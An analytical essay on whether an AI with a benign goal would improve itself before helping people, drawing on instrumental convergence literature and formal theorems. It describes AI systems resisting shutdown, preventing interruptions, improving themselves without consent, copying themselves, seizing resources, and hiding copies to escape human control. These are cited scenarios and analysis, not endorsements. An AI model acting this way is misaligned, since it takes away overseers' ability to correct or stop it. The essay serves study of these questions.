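# Would a well-intentioned AI improve itself before helping people?

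## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that works for people's benefit can help them now with the abilities it has, or it can improve its abilities first and help later. Suppose a health authority gives a system the task of reducing deaths from disease. The system could start treating patients today with existing drugs and diagnostic methods. It could also spend several years becoming a better medical researcher and only then turn to patients, perhaps with cures that no doctor has now. The system and the authority share the good goal of reducing deaths, but they can still disagree about how many years of treatment to give up for a better researcher, and about who gets to decide that.

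The question took shape over about fifty years. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, lukeprog (2012) finds a precursor in the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 described automata that build other automata more complex than themselves. Ten years later the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good opened that paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. In 1982, lukeprog also records, Good considered a plan that puts capability first.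 Since philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, people might build the machine and then ask it for the solutions. Under this plan, people rather than the machine decide the order.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit, considered a system that has a benevolent goal and can also improve itself. In a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the point about self-improvement to almost any sufficiently powerful system, including chess-playing robots (transcript in Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the idea "instrumental convergence" and stated it more cautiously.

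### Goals and the means to them

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The system can have any goal and be built in any way, and it does not need feelings or urges. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word misleads because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people file tax returns, which keeps them out of trouble and so helps them with nearly everything else they care about, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

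The tax return is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. In the disease case, fewer deaths is the final goal, while a patient database, a laboratory licence and a faster processor are instrumental ones. If the database stopped helping to prevent deaths, the system would have no reason to maintain it. Yudkowsky used the words "supergoal" and "subgoal" for the same distinction. The Alignment Forum's entry *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the kind of goal system he proposed, in which self-improvement is a subgoal whose desirability comes entirely from Friendliness, the single supergoal. Such a system does not value capability for its own sake, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the subgoal persists for as long as the system expects more capability to serve the supergoal.

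A benign goal is a final goal whose achievement would be good for people. The term requires less than Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", which he defined as a system whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. A benign goal does not specify what the system does or when. In a 1947 novelette by Jack Williamson, which lukeprog includes in the timeline, machines with the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist. The story is not evidence about real machines, but it illustrates how a good-sounding aim could be pursued by unacceptable means.

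Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom's version is that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The thesis covers good final goals too. The LessWrong entry *Instrumental convergence* describes four imaginary superintelligent machines, devoted to making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and creating a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. All four would benefit from efficient ways to transport matter and energy.

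But Bostrom's terms "a wide range" and "likely" leave room for exceptions. The thesis is also disputed. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow states it with self-improvement as one of the common means, then uses decision theory, the formal study of choice, to examine whether it is true.

### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement is any step a system takes to make itself more capable later. The system in the disease case could change its own code or its weights, the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine what it computes. It could gain computing power, say by renting another data centre, and screen more candidate drugs in the same time. It could learn by reading trial results or running its own experiments. Or it could build a successor, a better system that takes over the task, which is the route Good had in mind.

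These routes overlap. Learning often changes a network's weights. As Omohundro pointed out, a system that cannot change its own source code might build "proxy agents" to carry out the modified computations, or add a new layer of software over the old one and make the changes there. A rule against editing source code would not prevent any of this. Modification and replacement also share the risk of goal drift, in which they change what the system pursues. A better researcher that no longer aimed to reduce deaths would benefit neither the authority nor the original system.

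Of these routes, learning has the most standard measure. Bostrom explains the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision with it minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Suppose the system has two drugs, one of which saves 80 of every 100 patients and the other 60, but doesn't know which is which. Choosing blindly saves 70 on average. Knowing which drug is better saves 80, so the knowledge is worth ten lives per hundred patients. If the pharmacy stocks only one of the drugs, the same knowledge is worth nothing, because it changes no decision. Under the usual idealisations this value is never negative, but that doesn't justify studying forever, because the calculation leaves out the drawbacks of studying, including the patients who go untreated while the trial runs.

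Improving first means spending effort on self-improvement that could have gone to helping people now, in order to help more later. This tradeoff makes the timing question hard. A system that retrains itself overnight on machines that would otherwise stand idle is improving itself but not improving first, because nobody waits longer for help.

### Useful, first, and without asking

Someone who says that a well-intentioned AI "would improve itself" may be making any of three claims. The first is that greater capability would help the system reach its goal. The second is that the system should improve itself before it helps people. The third is that it is acceptable for the system to improve itself without the consent of the people responsible for it. People who argue about this tend to establish the first claim and then proceed as if they had established the other two.

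Instrumental convergence concerns what is useful to an agent, and Bostrom attaches conditions even to that. Intelligence and knowledge take time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to maintain, so an agent might do better with less of them. An agent that can rely on good expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

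An improvement can be well worth making and still be worth postponing, for example if a cheap treatment would save many people this year and research on the improvement could start next year with little loss. Deciding whether the improvement should come first therefore requires comparing the results of starting it now with the results of starting it later. Even if it should come first, it doesn't follow that the AI is permitted to go ahead. A surgeon may be right that five more years of training would let her save more lives over her career, but she still can't stop turning up for her hospital shifts without telling anyone.

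A benign goal does not settle any of this. The goal of fewer deaths ranks futures by how many people die in them. Whether better research leads to fewer deaths depends on the facts. If most deaths occur because known medicines do not reach the people who need them, a brilliant researcher will prevent relatively few. Whether research should come first depends on further facts, such as how quickly the system improves and how many people die in the meantime. A goal that counts only deaths also gives no weight to whether the system has permission.

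One could reply that a properly benign goal would include consent. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of Friendliness comes close to this, since it includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A system with that goal would have its own reason not to force its plan on people. However, death is on the same list, so the system would have to weigh preventing it against avoiding coercion, and might still override the authority's refusal.

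### Who authorises the improvement, and who starts it

Sanctioned improvement is self-improvement that the responsible people have authorised, and all other self-improvement is unsanctioned. In the disease case, the responsible people are the health authority and the company that makes the system. Suppose they grant the system six months of research on a fixed number of processors. A seventh month would be unsanctioned, and so would an extra processor that the system rented without permission, however good the results. Authorisation doesn't make the research wise. The same people could authorise ten years of research that ends up saving nobody, and all of it would be sanctioned.

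Who starts the improvement is a separate question. AI companies routinely retrain their models and replace them with newer ones. The model makes no choice when that happens, and its goals, if it has any, do not explain the improvement. The speed at which developers improve their systems is therefore evidence of what effort on improvement yields, but poor evidence of what a system would do if the decision were its own. A system can also start an improvement with people's approval, by proposing a period of research and waiting for an answer. The conflict in the disease case is sharpest when the system starts the improvement without asking.

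This report uses two terms from research on that conflict. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it, pause it or shut it down. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine serves a person's preferences while uncertain what they are.

### Weighing benefits that come later

The calculation that might lead a system to improve itself first uses expected value, which is the average of a plan's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that treating patients now would certainly save 10,000 lives, while ten years of research has a one in five chance of saving 80,000 and otherwise saves none. The research has an expected value of 16,000 lives, so a system that maximises expected lives saved will choose it, even though it will probably save no one.

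Discounting makes later benefits count for less. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of the same benefit today. At 3%, the 16,000 expected lives in ten years count as about 11,900 now, so research is still the better choice. At 5%, they count as about 9,800, and treatment becomes the better choice.

So a difference of two percentage points reverses the decision, even though the system's goal of saving lives is the same in both versions. The rate can reflect a preference for earlier benefits. It can also reflect the chance that the benefits never arrive, for example because the funding ends or someone switches the system off. It must not include the chance that the research fails, because the one-in-five figure already covers that risk.

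Two more quantities matter when the system can choose how long to keep improving. The growth rate, g, is the proportional rate at which capability rises when all effort goes into improvement. At 20% a year, capability doubles in a little under four years. The horizon, T, is the date after which the system stops counting benefits. If the health authority's programme runs for eight years and the system counts only the lives it saves in that time, the ten-year research plan is worth nothing to it at any discount rate.

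## Why a benign goal can favour improving first

Authors who expect a well-intentioned AI to improve its own abilities usually argue in a sentence or two that a more capable system can do more good. Getting from that claim to a decision about what to do this year takes six premises.

1. The agent's goal extends into the future, so benefits that arrive later count.
2. An improvement that the agent could make now would raise everything it achieves afterwards.
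3. Making the improvement costs the help that the agent would otherwise have given in the meantime.
4. The later gain is greater than that cost.
5. The improved agent still pursues the same goal.
6. Nobody stops the agent before the gain arrives.

If all six hold, the agent achieves more of its goal with the improvement than without it. Suppose the system in the disease case saves 1,000 lives a year and its programme runs for ten years. It could spend the first year retraining, treat nobody during that year, and work 20% more effectively from then on. Without the retraining, it saves 10,000 people. With the retraining, it saves 1,200 a year for nine years, or 10,800 people. Over six years, the two plans would save the same number. In a five-year programme, retraining would be a mistake, since the system would save 4,800 people instead of 5,000.

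A benign goal supplies the premise about the future if it concerns long-term outcomes, as reducing deaths over a decade does and getting tonight's patients through to the morning hardly does. The goal also determines what counts as help, and so what the agent gives up by waiting and gains later. The remaining premises are factual. The size of the gain and the time it takes depend on the machine and the diseases, whether the goal survives depends on engineering, and whether anyone stops the agent depends on other people.

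The agent can also help bring about some of the conditions that favour improving first. If retraining is worthwhile only when nobody interrupts it, the agent has a reason to prevent interruptions. It would have that reason whatever its goal was, so it could come into conflict even with people who share its goal.

### Improvements that last

The argument depends largely on how long an improvement lasts. A doctor who works an extra evening helps only that evening's patients, but if she learns a faster way to read scans, she saves a little time on every scan for the rest of her career. Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which came out in a conference volume the following year. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) argues that some changes to a system's software or hardware would help it reach its goals over its entire future. "Because they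 last forever", such changes can bring huge benefits, so systems will be highly motivated to find and make them.

An improvement helps only until a developer replaces the system or the work changes so much that the improvement no longer matters. If a developer will replace a model in eighteen months, the model has at most that long to make up for the time it spent improving, unless its successor inherits the gain.

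In the talk, Omohundro also pointed out that a modification which subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its whole future. He expected systems to deliberate carefully and study themselves in detail before changing anything, which would add to the time that improving takes. Even careful study may not be enough to preserve a system's goals. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) doubts that a goal will survive a better understanding of the world, since people often change their goals as they learn. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether an AI seeks improvement at all depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk from misaligned AI, and to align the improved version.

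Omohundro's argument does not depend on what the goal is, so he denied that harmless goals ensure harmless conduct. In his example, nobody gave the chess-playing robot a harmful goal, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to break into other machines to copy itself, and to steal resources. The conclusion is weaker than the example suggests, because Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a careful designer to counteract them.

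The robot and the disease system make the same kind of calculation, but a benign goal concerns people, so delaying work on it harms them. If the disease system spends a year studying first, patients it could have treated that year will die, whereas the same delay by the robot only means fewer games of chess.

### Self-improvement as a part of benevolence

Yudkowsky had already analysed a benevolent case in 2001, in which self-improvement is a subgoal of Friendliness. A subgoal's desirability depends on how likely it is to lead to the goal above it. In one of his examples, a goal has a desirability of 14.81, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to it has a desirability of 12.29. The desirability of self-improvement therefore depends on how likely it is to produce a more effective AI and how likely that AI is to still be Friendly.

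Yudkowsky wrote that programmers may want an AI to concentrate on long-term self-improvement instead of on immediate Friendliness to the people "within visible reach". He thought they should give the AI their own reason for wanting this, which is that a more powerful Friendly AI will benefit humanity later. Most of the AI's present actions will then go into self-improvement. He thought it would be wrong to make self-improvement a separate supergoal ranked above Friendliness. An AI with that ranking would presumably keep improving itself even when nobody stood to benefit.

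This is a sanctioned form of improving first, because the programmers choose the order. But Yudkowsky made an exception for commercial systems, which put their effort into tasks for present-day users. The same supergoal can therefore lead to a different order of work in different circumstances. The self-improving AI still keeps track of present-day Friendliness, so that it continues to learn from direct experience what Friendliness is.

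A young system may be unable to judge for itself whether an improvement will be worthwhile. Yudkowsky's solution was to let the programmers vouch for it. In his example, an AI at first gives a probability of 10% to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and the programmers affirm it in 9,000 of those. They also affirm it by mistake in nine of the 90,000 worlds where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 9,000 of the 9,009 worlds where the programmers affirm it, so hearing their affirmation raises the AI's probability to 99.9%.

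An exaggerated claim about the benefits of retraining could reach the system in the same way. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to claim 99% certainty when they have only 80%, because an AI that finds one in five such claims wrong will learn to discount them. But the AI finds out only afterwards, so a company that exaggerated the benefits of retraining could lead a system with a benign goal to neglect its patients for a year.

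*Creating Friendly AI* is a design for software with explicit goals. Developers now mostly make AI systems by training neural networks, and nobody can inspect such a network and identify a supergoal and its subgoals. The design is a good guide to what follows from a benevolent goal when a system reasons consistently, but it does not reliably predict how present systems behave.

### When more intelligence is worth little

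Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He gives more space to the exceptions. Intelligence takes resources, expert advice may be available instead, and some improvements are of no use to a particular agent. For example, an agent with inconsistent probabilities can fall victim to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. If the agent never bets, it has little to fear from this, and removing every inconsistency may not be worth the effort.

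Some final goals also include not knowing certain things. If a system's goal includes keeping patients' identities private, even from itself, then working out who the patients are would go against that goal.

The most important exception for a benign agent is that other people may have preferences about what it knows. Bostrom allows that these can give an agent a reason to prefer less knowledge and less intelligence. A chess robot would respect such preferences only when doing so helped its chess. A system that aims at people's good has a further reason to respect them, because overriding people's wishes may itself be bad for them. There could also be a practical reason. Suppose the health authority shares patient records only with a system its staff can still check. If the system became too complicated to check, it would lose access to the records and might save fewer people than before.

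### Vast aims and small tasks

Bostrom describes a special situation in which an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. The agent's final goals are fairly unbounded, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which could let it shape the future according to its preferences. Benevolent goals can easily be unbounded, because there is no obvious point at which people are well enough off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of building a galaxy full of happy beings.

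An aim favours preparation more when it extends far into the future and when the agent can achieve little of it now. Size alone makes no difference, because if the disease system served twice as many patients, the lives lost during the retraining year would double along with the extra lives saved afterwards. A distant aim leaves more time to benefit from an improvement, and an agent that can do almost nothing towards its aim at present gives up almost nothing by preparing. By contrast, a system with forty patients to treat tonight and the capacity to treat a hundred gains nothing from 20% more capacity. The case for improving first is therefore stronger for a benevolent agent with a vast, barely started project than for one with a small job that it can already do.

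The AI researcher Nate Soares has used the example of an AI system with the task of curing cancer. Such a system would have a strong reason to prepare first. A half-finished cure saves nobody, so by the standard of the task, the only drawback of preparation is the delay it adds, and it may add none. If the system would need twenty years at its present ability, and two years of self-improvement would double its speed, it would finish in twelve years.

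But the task as stated leaves out the people whom existing treatments could help in the meantime. If, in the fifth year, a patient dies of a tumour that doctors could have caught with the system's help, a system that counts only progress towards the cure would not count that death as a loss, though the people who set the task presumably would.

Even a very limited goal can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit, if it can do so without sacrificing anything it cares about. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less expected value than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value. In this example, though, the agent makes the paperclips before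 it accumulates the extra resources.

Discounting can weaken the case for preparation, depending on the delay between using resources and benefiting from them. Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment in technology. He also argues that an agent could discount the future exponentially and still find it worthwhile to launch another resource-gathering probe 100 million years from now. The resources the probe would gather are worth almost nothing when discounted to the present, but the value of the resources needed to launch it shrinks by the same factor. The discount rate matters a good deal in the disease case because patients go without treatment this year and the gains arrive over the following nine.

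### The pressure to hurry

People who expect AI systems to improve themselves also expect them to act quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns about superintelligent AI. A page in its online supplement, *Instrumental convergence* (not the LessWrong entry of that name), argues that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans to slower ones, all else equal. A plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes 100 years. If there were a 5% chance each year of something ruining the plan, the week-long plan would succeed 99.9% of the time and the century-long plan about 0.6% of the time.

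The page is about an AI with strange goals unrelated to human welfare, but its point about time also applies to benign goals. Suppose that at the end of each year there is a 15% chance that the disease programme permanently loses its funding. The system can expect to save about 5,400 patients if it treats them throughout the ten years, and about 5,200 if it retrains first. Retraining first saved 800 more patients when there was no risk of interruption, but with this risk it can be expected to save over a hundred fewer.

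An agent in a hurry may still have reason to improve itself first. In the cancer example, the plan that begins with two years of self-improvement is faster, so an agent that dislikes slow plans would choose it. According to the supplement, its superintelligence would also improve its own software to find better solutions to its other problems. "All else equal" rarely describes the choice between improving and not improving, because an improvement is meant to change what the agent can do.

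The supplement also describes a scenario in which self-improvement is a convergent goal but not the first priority. The AI first hides copies of itself, builds infrastructure that people cannot shut down and prevents competitors from appearing. It becomes much more powerful only after that. It may even have to act before it is ready, because other people could build a rival at a time it doesn't control.

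### From useful to first

The six premises don't rule out such a delay, because they compare making an improvement with never making it. The same is true of much of the literature. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since an agent can probably achieve more of whatever it wants by being smarter. This is a reason to expect self-improvement at some point, but it doesn't indicate when. Bostrom acknowledges a similar limit in his own thesis, writing that one can predict that agents will pursue the convergent goals, but not the specific actions they will take to pursue them.

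Yudkowsky's arithmetic has the same gap. In one of his examples, an AI that wants to cause a loud noise decides to flash a screen because flashing has a net desirability of 75.19 and not flashing has 0.95. This calculation is enough if the AI must act now or never. If it could also flash the screen an hour later, the calculation would need to include that option.

The same goes for self-improvement, which an agent could also put off or carry out gradually while it works. In the ten-year programme with secure funding, retraining in the first year saves 10,800 people, while putting it off until the second year saves 10,600. But suppose faster computers will arrive at the end of the first year and cut the retraining from twelve months to three. A system that waits for them saves 1,000 people in the first year, 900 in the second and 1,200 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 11,500.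 Either schedule saves more people than never retraining, but waiting now saves 700 more than retraining at once.

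## What the formal results prove about goals in general

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal case for instrumental convergence into mathematics. Proofs require explicit assumptions, and the one that matters most to whether an AI would improve itself first is how the mathematics represents time.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe made of separate regions. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action in each one. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. "Resources" includes energy and matter, but also techniques and whatever an agent needs to travel to a region it could not affect before.

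The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state. Each region gets a number based on its own state, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers. The agent picks a feasible plan that gives the highest total at the end. If a region's number is the same whatever state it is in, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

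A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region that produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Making solar panels, for example, takes energy that the panels later replace. By the paper's Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region has a cheap lunch that needs only resources an optimal plan leaves spare, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is a weak result, since another optimal plan might leave the region alone.

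Theorem 2 is stronger. If a cheap lunch in this region would let the agent achieve a better result in all the other regions than the best it could achieve without this region's resources, every optimal plan takes resources from this region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If the extra resources improve the result elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan still takes them.

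The proofs are each a few lines long, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They wanted to state that argument precisely so they could examine claims such as "a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone."

### A universe of four bits

Their example is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip one bit there between 0 and 1. The score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

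Suppose there are two regions of two bits each. The agent gets a point for each 1 in the first region, which holds two 0s. It is indifferent to the second region, which holds two 1s, and it starts with no energy. Using the first region alone, it can burn one 0 and use the energy to flip the other, for a score of 1. If it burns the two 1s in the second region instead, it has enough energy to flip both 0s and score 2. Because this score is higher, Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal plan takes energy from the second region.

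Suppose that people live in the second region and the agent cares about them somewhat, so that each 1 there is worth w points. The agent scores 1 + 2w if it leaves the region alone and 2 if it burns both bits, so it burns them whenever w is less than one half. At w = 0.4, burning scores 2 and leaving the region alone scores 1.8. At w = 0.6, the agent leaves the region alone and scores 2.2. An agent can therefore care about what happens to people and still strip the place where they live, because it cares more about something else.

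Delay alone doesn't lower the agent's score in this model, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares define utility so that "the value of a history is the value of its final state". In the example, the agent could burn a bit at step 1, burn another and flip the first 0 at step 2, and flip the second 0 at step 3. Or it could gather all its energy first, burning bits at steps 1 and 2 and flipping the 0s at steps 3 and 4. Both schedules score 2, as would one with a million-step pause in the middle.

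The order would matter if the agent earned a point for each valued bit that was a 1 at the end of each step. Over four steps, the agent that flips bits as it goes would earn 5 points. The agent that gathers all its energy first would earn 3, no more than it could have earned without touching the second region. But the model has no such scoring rule, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. The model supports acquiring resources at some point, but it cannot show that improving should come before helping.

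The states could include the effects of delay, for example by having untreated patients die as the steps go by. Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would be less informative. It applies only if the plan with extra resources ends better than the best plan without them, and if waiting kills people, checking that condition requires already knowing whether the extra resources are worth the delay.

The model also fits self-improvement poorly. The agent stands outside the regions it acts on, so nothing it does to the world changes how it thinks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that they can model "intelligence enhancement", but "only crudely". They suggest an agent whose actions normally have effects only once every hundred turns, but which can act more often once it has certain resources. They call such solutions somewhat ad hoc. Because only the final state counts, even this agent would gain nothing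 from acting faster unless it faced a deadline or the world was changing in the meantime.

### What most goals favour

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern one agent with one fixed utility function. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied what is optimal for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the agent in this model moves endlessly through a finite set of states and tries to maximise a discounted sum of the rewards it receives.

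A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state. To define "most goals", Turner and colleagues take any such list and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. A choice counts as optimal for most goals if it is optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. This definition doesn't assume that any particular kind of goal is common. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They also proved that for most goals, an agent that maximises its average reward does best by heading towards larger sets of possible final states.

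Maximising average reward over an endless future is the limiting case of discounting future reward less and less. Suppose an agent can step left into a room and stay there forever, or step right into a corridor that leads to three more rooms and choose one of those to stay in. The reward per step in each room and in the corridor is drawn once, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent does not discount, only the room it ends up in matters, and the best of the four rooms is on the right three times out of four. If it discounts so heavily that only the next step matters, it compares the room on the left with the corridor, and each is equally likely to be better.

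Between those extremes, the chance that going right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4. Here γ = 1/(1 + r) is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and r is the discount rate per step. The chance is about 74% when r is 5% and 62.5% when r is 100%.

The corridor corresponds to a period of preparation. An agent that maximises average reward ignores how bad or how long the corridor is, because no finite stretch of time affects an average over infinite time. If its rewards were lives saved, such an agent would let patients go untreated for a thousand years in exchange for a slight permanent improvement. So this result, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, leaves out what is lost by waiting, though in a different way. With ordinary discounting, the time in the corridor counts, and whether to enter it depends on the actual rewards.

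Tarsney objects more generally that theorems of this kind assume a good deal about either the agent's goals or its environment, so they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what they are claimed to show.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

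In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates Bostrom's claim that power, technology, resources and so on would be valuable for an agent to have from his claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list but denies that the second follows. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Whether an agent should pursue cognitive enhancement likewise depends on the drawbacks and risks of seeking it and on what else the agent could do.

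Some people reply that these costs will be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a related gap in a different argument. It argues that even if self-preservation is useful for most goals, it takes substantial additional assumptions to conclude that AI systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

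Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, and that without careful planning we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular act from n available acts. This is a low bar, since an act could pass it and still be unlikely.

If Sia's desires are random, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or more resources. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires that favours the first act has an equally probable mirror image that favours the second. In the mirror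 image, Sia likes each thing she had liked more than average less than average by the same amount.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a disadvantage to AI agents, accepts that Gallow found biases but no guarantees. But it notes that its argument needs only the biases towards preserving desires and keeping later choices open, both of which Gallow confirms.

A better objection to Gallow's treatment of self-improvement is that the equal odds apply to two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about the first step, and a single first step can begin many plans. Suppose an agent has ten moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. Each move can turn the dial by one unit in either direction or leave it in place. Or the agent can spend its first move getting a tool, after which each of the remaining nine moves can turn the dial by ten units or leave it in place. Is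 it better to get the tool first?

That depends on which goals are likely. The agent can reach the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 without the tool, and the 19 multiples of ten from −90 to 90 with it. If it values each position independently and at random, as Sia would, the tool slightly lowers its chance of reaching its favourite, because it has fewer positions to choose from. But suppose the goal is to get the dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. Getting the tool first is then strictly better for 170 of the 201 targets. Many goals people care about resemble the second kind, because getting closer to what one wants is usually better than staying far from it. Gallow's result is correct for the desires he samples, which lack this structure.

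### Power as a larger set of options

Tarsney accepts more of the convergence thesis than Gallow does, and he states its limits precisely. In his model, the agent faces a decision tree, which branches at choices and chance events and ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

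Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal with a random utility function. Each outcome must be equally likely to receive any given value, no pattern of values can be ruled out in advance, and the function must not value all outcomes equally. He assumes nothing else about which goals are likely.

Under the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Random agents are more likely to choose the more powerful position, but some might not, because they might not want the extra lotteries. A second definition requires the extra lotteries to extend the old ones in every direction, so that the agent could always shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes will choose a position that is more powerful in this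 second sense.

Gallow had already remarked that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Birthday candles that take no sacrifice to get are useful in the same sense, he wrote, but nobody expects a superintelligence to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what an agent will give up. If a position is more powerful in the second sense, then any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The theorem doesn't specify how small the risk must be, which depends on the agent's goal.

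Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, and he argues that information acquired without giving anything up never reduces an agent's options. But if the disease system spends a year retraining, it can save more patients later and loses every outcome in which the patients who died that year survived. Its options after retraining do not include all the options it had before, so neither definition ranks retraining above treatment. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices, if not all, involve such tradeoffs, and that real options will rarely satisfy either definition.

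Tarsney proves that no looser definition can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of one third. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

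| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position is more attractive in general without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

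The convergence results are more informative if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney thinks the results may be relatively uninformative about what future AI agents will do if those agents live in a world like the present one, where power is divided and seeking it is risky.

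### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Tarsney and Gallow treat an agent's present desires as the standard for judging its future. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal at all. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it still has. While it has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal.

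In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, a co-author, agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and can be instrumentally rational. He denies only that abandoning the goal is irrational. The paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and Southan allows that they might keep them for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality.

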